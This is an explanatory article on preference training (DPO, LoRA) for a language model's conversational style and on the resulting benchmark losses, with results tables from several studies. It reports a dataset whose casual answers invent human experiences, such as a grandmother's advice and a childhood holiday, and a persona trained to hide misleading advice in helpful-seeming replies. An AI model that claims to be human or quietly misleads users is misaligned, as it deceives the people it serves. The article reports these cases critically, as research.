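# Training a language model's conversational style with preference data while preserving its benchmark performance

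## What is conversational style in a language model, and how is it trained?

Conversational style is the tone, register, length, formatting and warmth of a language model's answers, as distinct from what they assert. A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer users. Developers often adjust style late in training, when the model already answers questions and follows instructions. They train it on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. They hope the model will talk more naturally or warmly and otherwise be as good as before. They check whether anything else has changed by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a fixed scoring method.

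### Style, knowledge and capability

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on top of Mont Blanc. A formal answer might be "Water boils at approximately 84 °C at the summit." A chatty one might be "Cooler than you'd think! Around 84 degrees, so your pasta will take a while." The two answers give the same temperature but differ in style. If a model replied in the same chatty tone that water boils at 100 degrees everywhere, it would have the style but lack the knowledge, meaning the facts a model can state. A model with no figure for Mont Blanc might still work one out, since the boiling point falls by roughly one degree for every 300 metres of height and the summit stands at about 4,800 metres, which gives 100 minus 16, or 84. Working this out is a capability, meaning a task the model can do.

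Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) made a similar distinction in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced the training method most used for style. They wrote that a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should not make them in its own code. Likewise, a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, without asserting it in half of its answers. On this view, preference training selects a way of responding from the model's much wider knowledge and abilities.

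A model's manner can change a lot while the substance of its answers stays nearly the same. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave small open models a range of personas and asked them where to buy steroids. The original Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, also called weights), flatly declined. The sarcastic version declined with a joke about becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one with an image of rivers carving stone. Maiya and colleagues describe this as a change in manner rather than content. The content did change slightly in the protective version, which also recommended seeing a professional about legitimate medical uses, advice missing from the original model's refusal.

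### From pretraining to preference training

Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights so that it predicts each next token better. The resulting model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

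$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the answer. These same probabilities determine both the facts a model states and its tone.

A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, using a method that many later developers followed. The researchers started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. A team of 40 contractors wrote the examples, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's own outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward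 model. This separate network reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers that people would prefer. Finally, the assistant answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant's weights to produce higher-scoring answers.

Training a model using rankings and a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. With RLHF, the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A model trained to follow instructions in this way is called an instruct model, and it is the usual starting point for style training.

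Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer over the other:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-reward answer's chance to about 73%.

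The reinforcement learning step does not maximize reward alone. It maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, beta (β) times the KL divergence between the model in training and a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one set of output probabilities has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

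The divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the trained model, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two models give identical probabilities. If the reference model opens half its replies with "Good day" and half with "Sure thing", and the trained model opens 90% with "Sure thing", the divergence over that one choice is about 0.37. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is reliable only for answers like those in its own training data, and without the penalty the trained model may come to produce only a few high-scoring replies.

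Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but trains directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It remains a standard stage in training open models. *Jais 2* (2026), for example, describes a family of Arabic-centred models trained with DPO on more than 200,000 pairs covering general conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction following. Style training uses the same method on a narrower range of data.

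### Making a style pair

A style pair contains two answers to the same prompt, only one of which is in the desired style. One way to make a pair is to rewrite an existing answer. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) uses a doctor's original reply as the rejected answer and a more soothing version of it as the chosen one. Because the rewrite starts from the doctor's text, the medical advice has a fair chance of staying the same in both answers.

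Writing thousands of such pairs by hand is slow, so developers often have a model write both replies. In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, Çalık and Akkus (2025) used the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, to generate personal and general-knowledge questions. The 70-billion-parameter version then answered each question twice, under two system prompts, which are instructions the model receives before the user's message. One prompt called for casual talk, as if to a buddy, with contractions, jokes and emojis, and the other for formal, neutral and precise prose. The casual reply became the chosen answer and the formal reply the rejected one. The dataset has 10,884 samples on 256 topics.

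One of its questions asks for a simple explanation of quantum entanglement, and both answers are recognizably about the same physics. The chosen answer opens with "Quantum entanglement, man it's like, this crazy cool phenomenon in physics" and then uses two balls as a comparison. The rejected answer opens with a textbook definition about particles whose states can't be described independently.

In other rows, the chosen answer contains claims of human experience. The reply to a beginner who struggles with meditation includes "I've been there too", and in response to a question about good advice, the model recounts what its grandmother said. The system prompt for casual replies told the model that it was a human and did not need to mention being an AI. These pairs reward false statements about the speaker as well as a friendly tone, and the training method cannot separate the two.

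Maiya and colleagues used two models to make their preference pairs. For each of 11 personas, they wrote a "constitution", a list of about ten first-person statements, such as one about being willing to tease gently. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, generated the chosen answers with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model being trained generated the rejected answers to the same prompts without the constitution. After DPO, they added a round of SFT on 12,000 transcripts in which the newly trained model described its own character or talked with itself in the same persona.

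General-purpose preference data also carry style, even when nobody intends it. For part of the data behind *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family, the developers took chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, assuming that the larger model's answer is usually better. Larger models also write longer answers, so these pairs favoured length. Pairs ranked by an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers, did too. The developers found the extra length useful for reasoning tasks but a nuisance in ordinary conversation.

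### The DPO loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Rafailov and colleagues derived theirs from the RLHF objective, average reward minus β times KL divergence, whose best possible solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives

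$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is a loss with no reward model in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

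$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those pairs. Each pair has a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ (w for winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (l for loser). $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The fraction is an answer's probability now divided by its probability at the start, and its natural logarithm, $\rho(y)$, is the answer's log-ratio. Beta scales the difference between the two log-ratios.

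DPO's only objective is to lower the loss averaged over thousands of preference pairs. For example, consider one pair with β = 0.1. Before training, the model is identical to its reference, so both log-ratios are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Later in training, the chosen answer's log-ratio is +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable as it was, and the rejected answer's is −3, which makes it about a twentieth as probable. The margin between the log-ratios is 5, which becomes 0.5 when multiplied by β. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.622, the loss is now about 0.474.

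The loss depends only on the margin. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one also have a margin of 5 and give the same loss of 0.474, even though the chosen answer is now less probable than before training. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Nathan Lambert points to a DPO run on a small Olmo model in which the margin widened while the probability of the chosen answers gradually fell.

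*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports a related result for pairs in which people wrote both answers. Across two datasets and two instruct models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, DPO always widened the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, but it also made the human-written answers less probable as a group. Part of that drop is expected, since the group includes the rejected answers. Describing DPO as "training on human answers" can therefore be misleading, because it trains on the contrast between answers.

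In the same example, a margin of 5 brings the loss down to about 0.08 when β = 0.5, but the margin would have to reach 25 to give the same loss when β = 0.1. A large β therefore lets the model fit the preference pairs while staying close to the reference model, whereas a small β allows and encourages it to move further away. Çalık and Akkus used 0.1, as did Maiya and colleagues.

### LoRA and on-policy data

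Neither the pairs nor β settles which weights training may change. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. Many style projects use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, designed to make fine-tuning cheap. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, grids of numbers that multiply whatever passes through a layer. LoRA freezes an original matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W_0$. An input $x$ to the layer then produces

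$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

$B$ starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. The width of the thin matrices is the rank, $r$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$, so the model runs as fast as the original.

Çalık and Akkus chose rank 8, hoping that a small change would preserve general knowledge. Their runs on three instruct models of roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters took two to four hours each on two GPUs. Maiya and colleagues used rank 64 on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. A low rank restricts the directions in which a matrix can change but not the size of the change, so it is a weaker safeguard than the small share of trained weights suggests.

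It also matters whether the answers are on-policy, meaning sampled from the model being trained. In the original DPO recipe, both answers in a pair come from the reference model, so the data are on-policy when training starts. In Maiya and colleagues' data, only the rejected answers were on-policy. Çalık and Akkus trained three smaller models on answers from Llama 3 70B, so none of their data were on-policy.

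There is some direct evidence that the difference has consequences outside the trained behaviour. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of chosen answers for training a model to decline unsafe requests: refusals written by people, and refusals the model itself produced when a system prompt asked for them. The human-written refusals were highly improbable under the model. Training on them made it refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns from new data. Training on the model's own refusals taught it to decline without these side effects. This evidence concerns refusals rather than a warm or casual style, but a friendly reply written by a person can be just as improbable under a model.

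### The benchmarks, and the "alignment tax"

Work on style training often uses the benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), tests multi-step reasoning with 8,500 grade-school math word problems. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions on subjects such as health and law that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception.

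IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 541 prompts built around 25 types of instruction, such as staying under a word count, using no commas, or ending with an exact phrase. The strict score counts only answers that pass as written. A looser score also counts answers that pass once the program has removed formatting asterisks, the first line or the last line, since many models open with "Sure, here it is" and close with "Hope it helps". Of the four benchmarks, IFEval most directly tests how an answer is written.

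A drop in such scores after training is a benchmark regression. When the training was meant to align the model, researchers often call the drop an alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant it broadly, as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". LessWrong's entry on the term describes a range from no tax, where a developer loses nothing by aligning a system, to a maximum tax, where an aligned system is useless.

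The term "alignment tax" soon took on a narrower, measurable meaning. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) uses it to mean that aligned models perform worse than raw ones, and Ouyang and colleagues used it for drops in scores on public test sets after RLHF. The same concern about lost performance applies to making a model chattier, although that is hardly alignment in Christiano's sense.

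Style training can affect mathematical performance because the weights that produce "Sure thing" in place of "Good day" also produce the steps of a GSM8K solution. This can happen even though the casual and formal answers about entanglement contain no arithmetic, and no pair in a pure style dataset marks a correct sum as better than an incorrect one. LoRA freezes the original matrices, but the added term $BAx$ acts on every input, including mathematics problems that look nothing like the training prompts. The reference model offers partial protection because DPO compares the two models only on the answers in the preference pairs, so the loss does not measure any decline in arithmetic.

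## What happened to benchmark scores in published style-training runs?

In most published style-training runs, knowledge scores such as MMLU change little. Larger losses appear on some tests, usually those of instruction following, code or hard mathematics, and are easy to miss in an average over several benchmarks. A clear example is the experiment by Çalık and Akkus, who trained three instruct models to prefer casual answers to formal ones.

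### One large loss inside a small average

Çalık and Akkus ran DPO for one pass through their 10,884 pairs. They then compared each model with its starting version on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public suite of six benchmarks. Besides IFEval, the suite contains BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MuSR (reasoning over long stories) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). Each cell below gives the scores before and after training, and the change.

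| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 74.08 → 64.97 (−9.11) | 75.85 → 72.84 (−3.01) | 63.80 → 54.51 (−9.29) |
| BBH | 28.24 → 28.01 (−0.23) | 34.89 → 34.48 (−0.41) | 29.68 → 32.70 (+3.02) |
| MATH, level 5 | 8.68 → 8.45 (−0.23) | 0.00 → 0.00 (0.00) | 5.89 → 7.62 (+1.73) |
| GPQA | 1.23 → 0.78 (−0.45) | 5.48 → 6.49 (+1.01) | 5.37 → 5.03 (−0.34) |
| MuSR | 1.60 → 2.00 (+0.40) | 8.45 → 8.42 (−0.03) | 8.48 → 9.39 (+0.91) |
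| MMLU-Pro | 29.60 → 30.01 (+0.41) | 36.52 → 37.76 (+1.24) | 27.97 → 28.00 (+0.03) |

In Çalık and Akkus's study, IFEval scores fell for all three models, while the largest loss in the other 15 comparisons was 0.45 points. They reported average changes of −1.20 points for Llama, −0.20 for Qwen and −0.65 for Mistral, and concluded that the models had no noticeable loss of accuracy. They noted that IFEval accounted for most of the decline. Without it, the average changes are −0.02 points for Llama, +0.36 for Qwen and +1.07 for Mistral.

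The published average of 23.57 for the original Llama model is wrong. Its six scores average about 23.9, so the drop is about 1.5 points rather than 1.2. More importantly, the average hides a nine-point loss on one test, because a loss that size lowers a six-test average by only 1.5 points. A developer who needs the model to obey word limits and output formats would notice the nine-point loss. A casual style can itself break such instructions, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that the model understands them less well.

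The other scores held steady, but this is limited evidence that performance was preserved, because several of them had almost no room to fall. The leaderboard rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing scores zero. Llama's 1.23 on GPQA corresponds to about 26% of questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. Qwen scored 0.00 on the mathematics test both before and after training, so that test could not have shown a loss. Qwen 2.5 7B does well on other mathematics tests, so the zero probably means that the scoring program could not read its answers. The useful evidence comes from BBH and MMLU-Pro, where all three models started well above chance and lost at most 0.41 points.

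Çalık and Akkus attribute the small changes to the low LoRA rank of 8. They did not train the same models at a higher rank, so they did not test whether rank made the difference.

### What the voters chose

The gain in style was large. Çalık and Akkus built a website that showed visitors two unlabelled answers, one from a trained model and one from its starting version, and collected 2,000 votes on 500 questions. Voters picked the trained Llama 89.6% of the time, the trained Qwen 89.5% and the trained Mistral 79.6%. If each pair received a third of the votes, the sampling error on each figure is one or two percentage points.

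The voters were mostly high school students who were not native English speakers, recruited through links in student communities, along with some adults. Their task was to pick the more human-like answer, not the more useful or accurate one. The researchers removed emojis from the answers so that voters could not use them to identify the trained model. But they generated the questions by the same method as the training prompts, so the vote covers the kind of conversation the models were trained on.

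One of the published pairs shows how much the wording of the task matters. Asked for a favourite childhood memory, the trained model invents a beach holiday at the age of eight, with siblings, a digging contest and a rainstorm. The original model answers that it is an AI without memories and lists some that people often cherish. Anyone asked which reply is more human-like will choose the first, even though it is fiction. A selection rate near 90% therefore shows that training made the replies more human-like, but it is weak evidence of whether users would want them.

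There is some evidence that people prefer less human-like answers. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) scored more than 400,000 examples from preference and usage datasets for human-like tone, comparing the probability a small language model assigns to a text after "he said" or "she said" with the probability it assigns after "it said". On matched prompts, the answers people preferred were less human-like than the ones they rejected. Participants in a user study felt that pleasantries made answers wordier and less informative, and that phrases such as "I can imagine that feeling" could mislead. Cheng and colleagues then used DPO to train a model towards less human-like language, and report that it maintained its performance.

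### Personas and multiple-choice tests

Maiya and colleagues set out to change a model's whole persona, and their training had more safeguards. The prompts came from LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen instructions, and from a larger set written to bring out each trait in a persona's constitution. The loss had two terms in addition to DPO's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

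$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen answers, which grows when DPO makes them less probable. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalizes divergence from the reference model at each token, and λ sets its weight.

For the SFT stage, which Maiya and colleagues call introspection, the model answered ten prompts about its own character 1,000 times each. One prompt asked for a long Wikipedia-style biography. The model also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then merged the LoRA matrices from the two stages.

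They measured general ability for three of the 11 personas on five benchmarks: TruthfulQA, MMLU, WinoGrande (choosing which of two options fits a gap in a sentence), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) and ARC Challenge (school science questions). The "flourishing" persona puts the good of humanity first, the "loving" one is gentle and supportive, and the "misaligned" one hides bad advice in apparently helpful answers. The scores below are percentages with standard errors.

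| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, original | 45.9 ± 1.2 | 72.6 ± 1.3 | 60.8 ± 0.5 | 59.2 ± 1.4 | 67.4 ± 3.3 |
| Flourishing | 42.9 ± 1.1 | 71.5 ± 1.3 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 56.0 ± 1.5 | 64.1 ± 3.4 |
| Loving | 45.4 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 1.3 | 58.6 ± 0.5 | 58.4 ± 1.4 | 65.3 ± 3.4 |
| Misaligned | 34.1 ± 1.1 | 68.8 ± 1.3 | 56.7 ± 0.5 | 41.9 ± 1.4 | 53.9 ± 3.6 |
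| **Qwen 2.5 7B**, original | 54.7 ± 1.2 | 59.5 ± 1.4 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 59.0 ± 1.4 | 74.1 ± 3.1 |
| Flourishing | 47.9 ± 1.2 | 70.2 ± 1.3 | 60.4 ± 0.5 | 61.3 ± 1.4 | 74.2 ± 3.1 |
| Loving | 47.4 ± 1.2 | 70.0 ± 1.3 | 59.3 ± 0.5 | 60.5 ± 1.4 | 74.4 ± 3.1 |
| Misaligned | 35.6 ± 1.1 | 67.2 ± 1.3 | 58.2 ± 0.5 | 52.7 ± 1.5 | 73.5 ± 3.1 |
| **Gemma 3 4B**, original | 43.9 ± 1.2 | 61.2 ± 1.4 | 50.1 ± 0.5 | 59.0 ± 1.4 | 60.6 ± 3.5 |
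| Flourishing | 44.5 ± 1.1 | 62.7 ± 1.4 | 56.1 ± 0.5 | 57.3 ± 1.4 | 59.5 ± 3.5 |
| Loving | 46.6 ± 1.2 | 64.6 ± 1.3 | 55.4 ± 0.5 | 57.2 ± 1.4 | 59.2 ± 3.5 |
| Misaligned | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 61.8 ± 1.4 | 53.8 ± 0.5 | 49.3 ± 1.5 | 56.8 ± 3.5 |

In Maiya and colleagues' character training runs, Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by 6.8 points with the flourishing persona and 7.3 with the loving one, about four times the standard error of the difference. The same personas left Gemma's score level or slightly higher, so the effect seems to depend on the starting model. Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training does not degrade capability and that only the misaligned persona caused notable losses, which understates the drops in Qwen's score.

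On Llama the losses are smaller but consistent. All ten scores for the two benevolent personas are below the original model's, by an average of 2.4 points for flourishing and 1.3 for loving. Most of these drops could individually be due to chance, although the 2.2-point drop on HellaSwag is hard to explain as noise. The losses on MMLU are probably more certain than its large errors suggest. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, which should give an error of around 0.4 points for the whole test. An error of 3.3 points is about what averaging the separate errors of its 57 subjects would give. If the error was calculated that way, Llama's 3.3-point drop with the flourishing persona is probably real.

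Qwen's WinoGrande score rose unexpectedly, by 10.7 points with the flourishing persona, 10.5 with the loving one and 7.7 with the misaligned one. Maiya and colleagues do not explain the gain. Better reasoning probably isn't the cause, since the misaligned persona, which was trained to mislead, also improved. The original Qwen scored only 59.5% on a test where guessing gets 50%, so perhaps it handled the test's format badly and any further training helped. Because of this gain, the flourishing Qwen averages 1.5 points higher than the original across the five tests, despite its TruthfulQA loss.

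The misaligned persona lost points because DPO rewarded wrong answers. Under its constitution, the model should give advice that seems plausible but may mislead, so many of the chosen answers to ordinary LIMA questions were subtly wrong. The training therefore changed the content of the model's answers, as intended. Llama lost 17.3 points on ARC Challenge and 13.5 on MMLU. Qwen lost 19.1 points on TruthfulQA but only 0.6 on MMLU, which suggests that it kept most of its knowledge but became more inclined to favour false statements.

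The table is of limited use to a developer who wants a chattier model, for two reasons. It covers only the three personas most concerned with values, and no benchmark scores exist for the sarcastic, humorous or nonchalant ones, which are closer to pure style. The tests are also all multiple-choice and are scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The model never writes an answer, so these tests could not have detected the kind of loss that Çalık and Akkus found on IFEval. Maiya and colleagues describe their suite as only a first check and suggest adding programming, creative writing and tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

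### System prompts and steering as alternatives

A developer can also change a model's persona without training it, most simply with a system prompt. Another method, activation steering, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it generates text. Maiya and colleagues compared how well personas produced by these two methods and by character training withstood attempts to break them.

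Each model answered 500 prompts with each of eight added instructions, such as one to ignore any role-play and respond naturally. A separate classifier then predicted the persona from each reply. Prompted personas often reverted to the standard helpful assistant. Steered personas persisted well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Trained personas did best on average across the models.

Adding the introspection stage to DPO made the personas easier for the classifier to identify in another test. The original model wrote the first reply in its usual voice, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model continued the conversation. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when every persona is identified correctly, was 0.79 for Llama after DPO alone and 0.95 after both stages. It rose from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

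The trained models also wrote more coherent replies, according to an LLM judge. They won 89.2% of comparisons against the system prompt on Llama, 93.4% on Qwen and 56.5% on Gemma. They won 78.4%, 94.4% and 82.1% against steering, which sometimes exaggerated a trait until the text became incoherent. For example, a Llama model steered to be sarcastic answered a question about vaccines with a long chain of hyphenated capitals. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the chosen answers for DPO, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own. The researchers acknowledge that using models as evaluators risks circularity.

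This comparison measures how firmly and fluently each method produces a persona. Maiya and colleagues did not run the prompted or steered models through the five benchmarks, so their experiment does not show whether a system prompt would also have lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score by seven points. They do cite earlier work in which stronger steering was associated with lower MMLU scores.

### The human-like pairs again, with a correction for length

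Other researchers have since reused the 10,884 human-like pairs, and their scores complicate the picture. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, wanted preference training to pay less attention to superficial features such as length. Their method adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{debias}}$$

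A small classifier uses the difference between the model's internal representations of the two answers to predict whether the chosen one is longer. The debiasing term pushes the model towards representations from which the classifier cannot predict this. It does so by lowering an estimate of the mutual information between the representation and the length label, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Li and colleagues set λ to 1 and β to 0.1, and trained for one epoch. They also built corrections for formatting and sycophancy but tested those on reward models. The run on the human-like pairs corrects only for length.

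The experiment used two 8-billion-parameter models: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through preference training at Meta, and an open Llama 3 model that had been through SFT only. The paper compares the corrected run with plain DPO. The table below adds each model's score before any training on the pairs, taken from another experiment in the same paper with the same test settings. RACE tests reading comprehension, ProcessBench tests whether a model can find errors in worked solutions, and HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

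| Benchmark | Llama 3.1: start | DPO | DPO, corrected | SFT model: start | DPO | DPO, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.93 | 82.11 | 82.56 | 74.83 | 75.89 | 77.26 |
| HellaSwag | 77.21 | 74.84 | 75.10 | 72.51 | 66.56 | 73.91 |
| IFEval | 72.83 | 73.57 | 74.68 | 44.92 | 38.26 | 41.59 |
| MMLU | 72.31 | 71.36 | 71.54 | 54.45 | 48.92 | 57.01 |
| ProcessBench | 25.39 | 26.75 | 27.60 | 4.46 | 4.28 | 6.93 |
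| RACE | 66.50 | 69.98 | 70.29 | 79.21 | 79.27 | 79.97 |
| BBH | 64.52 | 67.22 | 66.99 | 61.20 | 59.73 | 62.34 |
| HumanEval | 70.12 | 62.80 | 69.51 | 60.98 | 59.15 | 59.15 |
| TriviaQA | 32.64 | 55.12 | 55.29 | 48.53 | 47.45 | 48.93 |
| Average of the nine | 62.83 | 64.86 | 65.95 | 55.68 | 53.28 | 56.34 |

Li and colleagues report an average of 60.12 for the corrected SFT model, a gain of 6.84 points over plain DPO, but its nine scores average 56.34, a gain of 3.06.

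Plain DPO raised Llama 3.1's average by two points, but all of the gain came from TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, where the score rose by 22 points. Pairs of casual and formal chat can hardly have taught the model that much trivia. More likely, it began to phrase its answers in a way the scoring program accepted. Without TriviaQA, the average fell from 66.6 to 66.1. The loss this time was in programming, where the model solved 115 of the HumanEval problems before training and 103 after. After DPO with the length correction, it solved 114.

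Llama 3.1's IFEval score did not fall, although Llama 3 8B lost nine points after training on the same pairs. The starting models, training software and test set-ups all differ, so the cause is uncertain. The SFT model lost 6.7 points on IFEval, 5.5 on MMLU and 6.0 on HellaSwag. The correction recovered half of the IFEval loss and raised MMLU and HellaSwag above their starting values. A model that has never had preference training may lose benchmark performance more easily when trained on a narrow set of pairs, but two models are too few to establish that.

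Shorter answers alone do not explain the recovery. Li and colleagues also tried an existing variant of DPO that controls for length. On the SFT model, its answers averaged about 407 tokens, compared with 405 for the new method and 437 for plain DPO. Its benchmark average was still 53.29, the same as plain DPO's. The new method's debiasing term may also restrain changes to the model's internal representations more generally, but the experiment does not test this.

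The researchers also had an LLM judge compare each trained model with its starting version on Arena-Hard, a collection of difficult user requests. They told the judge to look for mistakes and to weigh helpfulness, relevance and concision. After plain DPO, Llama 3.1 won 44.1% of these comparisons and the SFT model won 38.6%. With the correction, they won 49.1% and 45.3%. So the judge rated these two models slightly worse after training on the same pairs that had brought a similar model, Llama 3 8B, nearly 90% of the votes for human-likeness. Li and colleagues did not measure human-likeness, and the correction may have reduced it.

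### A deployed social chatbot

These experiments used models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and a few hours of training. Nie, Guan and colleagues at Meta (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026) trained 15 successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter model to hold engaging conversations on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They used SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and much of the training signal came from annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. The seventh version, the last before the public launch in July 2024, scored below Llama 3 70B on all eight benchmarks they compared.

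| Benchmark | Llama 3 70B | Seventh version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.6 | 79.5 | −4.1 |
| IFEval | 87.5 | 84.8 | −2.7 |
| HumanEval | 80.5 | 77.4 | −3.1 |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 86.0 | 66.6 | −19.4 |
| GSM8K | 95.1 | 92.3 | −2.8 |
| MATH | 68.0 | 50.5 | −17.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 94.8 | 93.1 | −1.7 |
| GPQA | 46.7 | 39.3 | −7.4 |

Scores fell by about three points on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and HumanEval, a code test, but by more than 17 points on the other test in each area. A developer who used only GSM8K and HumanEval would have missed the larger losses. Nie and colleagues had tried to prevent such losses by mixing Meta's Llama 3.1 training data into both SFT and DPO. They describe the overall result as competitive and say that general ability did not degrade catastrophically, which is fair for a product meant for social chat but would not be for a general assistant.

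The training data in this project also covered safety, image generation and search, and the benchmark comparison does not isolate the effect of any one stage, so the results do not show the effect of style training alone. They do show that scores can recover during a long project. The IFEval score rose from about 75% in the second version to 84.8% by the seventh, while annotators marked and rewrote replies that broke a character's instructions. Over the same period, the share of replies with such violations fell from 26.6% to 7.5%.

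### Narrower changes

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) trained models to avoid stock phrases in fiction, such as a "voice barely above a whisper". The name Elara, for instance, appeared about 85,000 times as often in stories by Gemma 3 12B as in human text. Their preference pairs differ in one token. Each prompt is a story that breaks off just before a cliché. The rejected token would begin the cliché, and the chosen tokens would begin plausible alternatives, such as Nadia or Freya.

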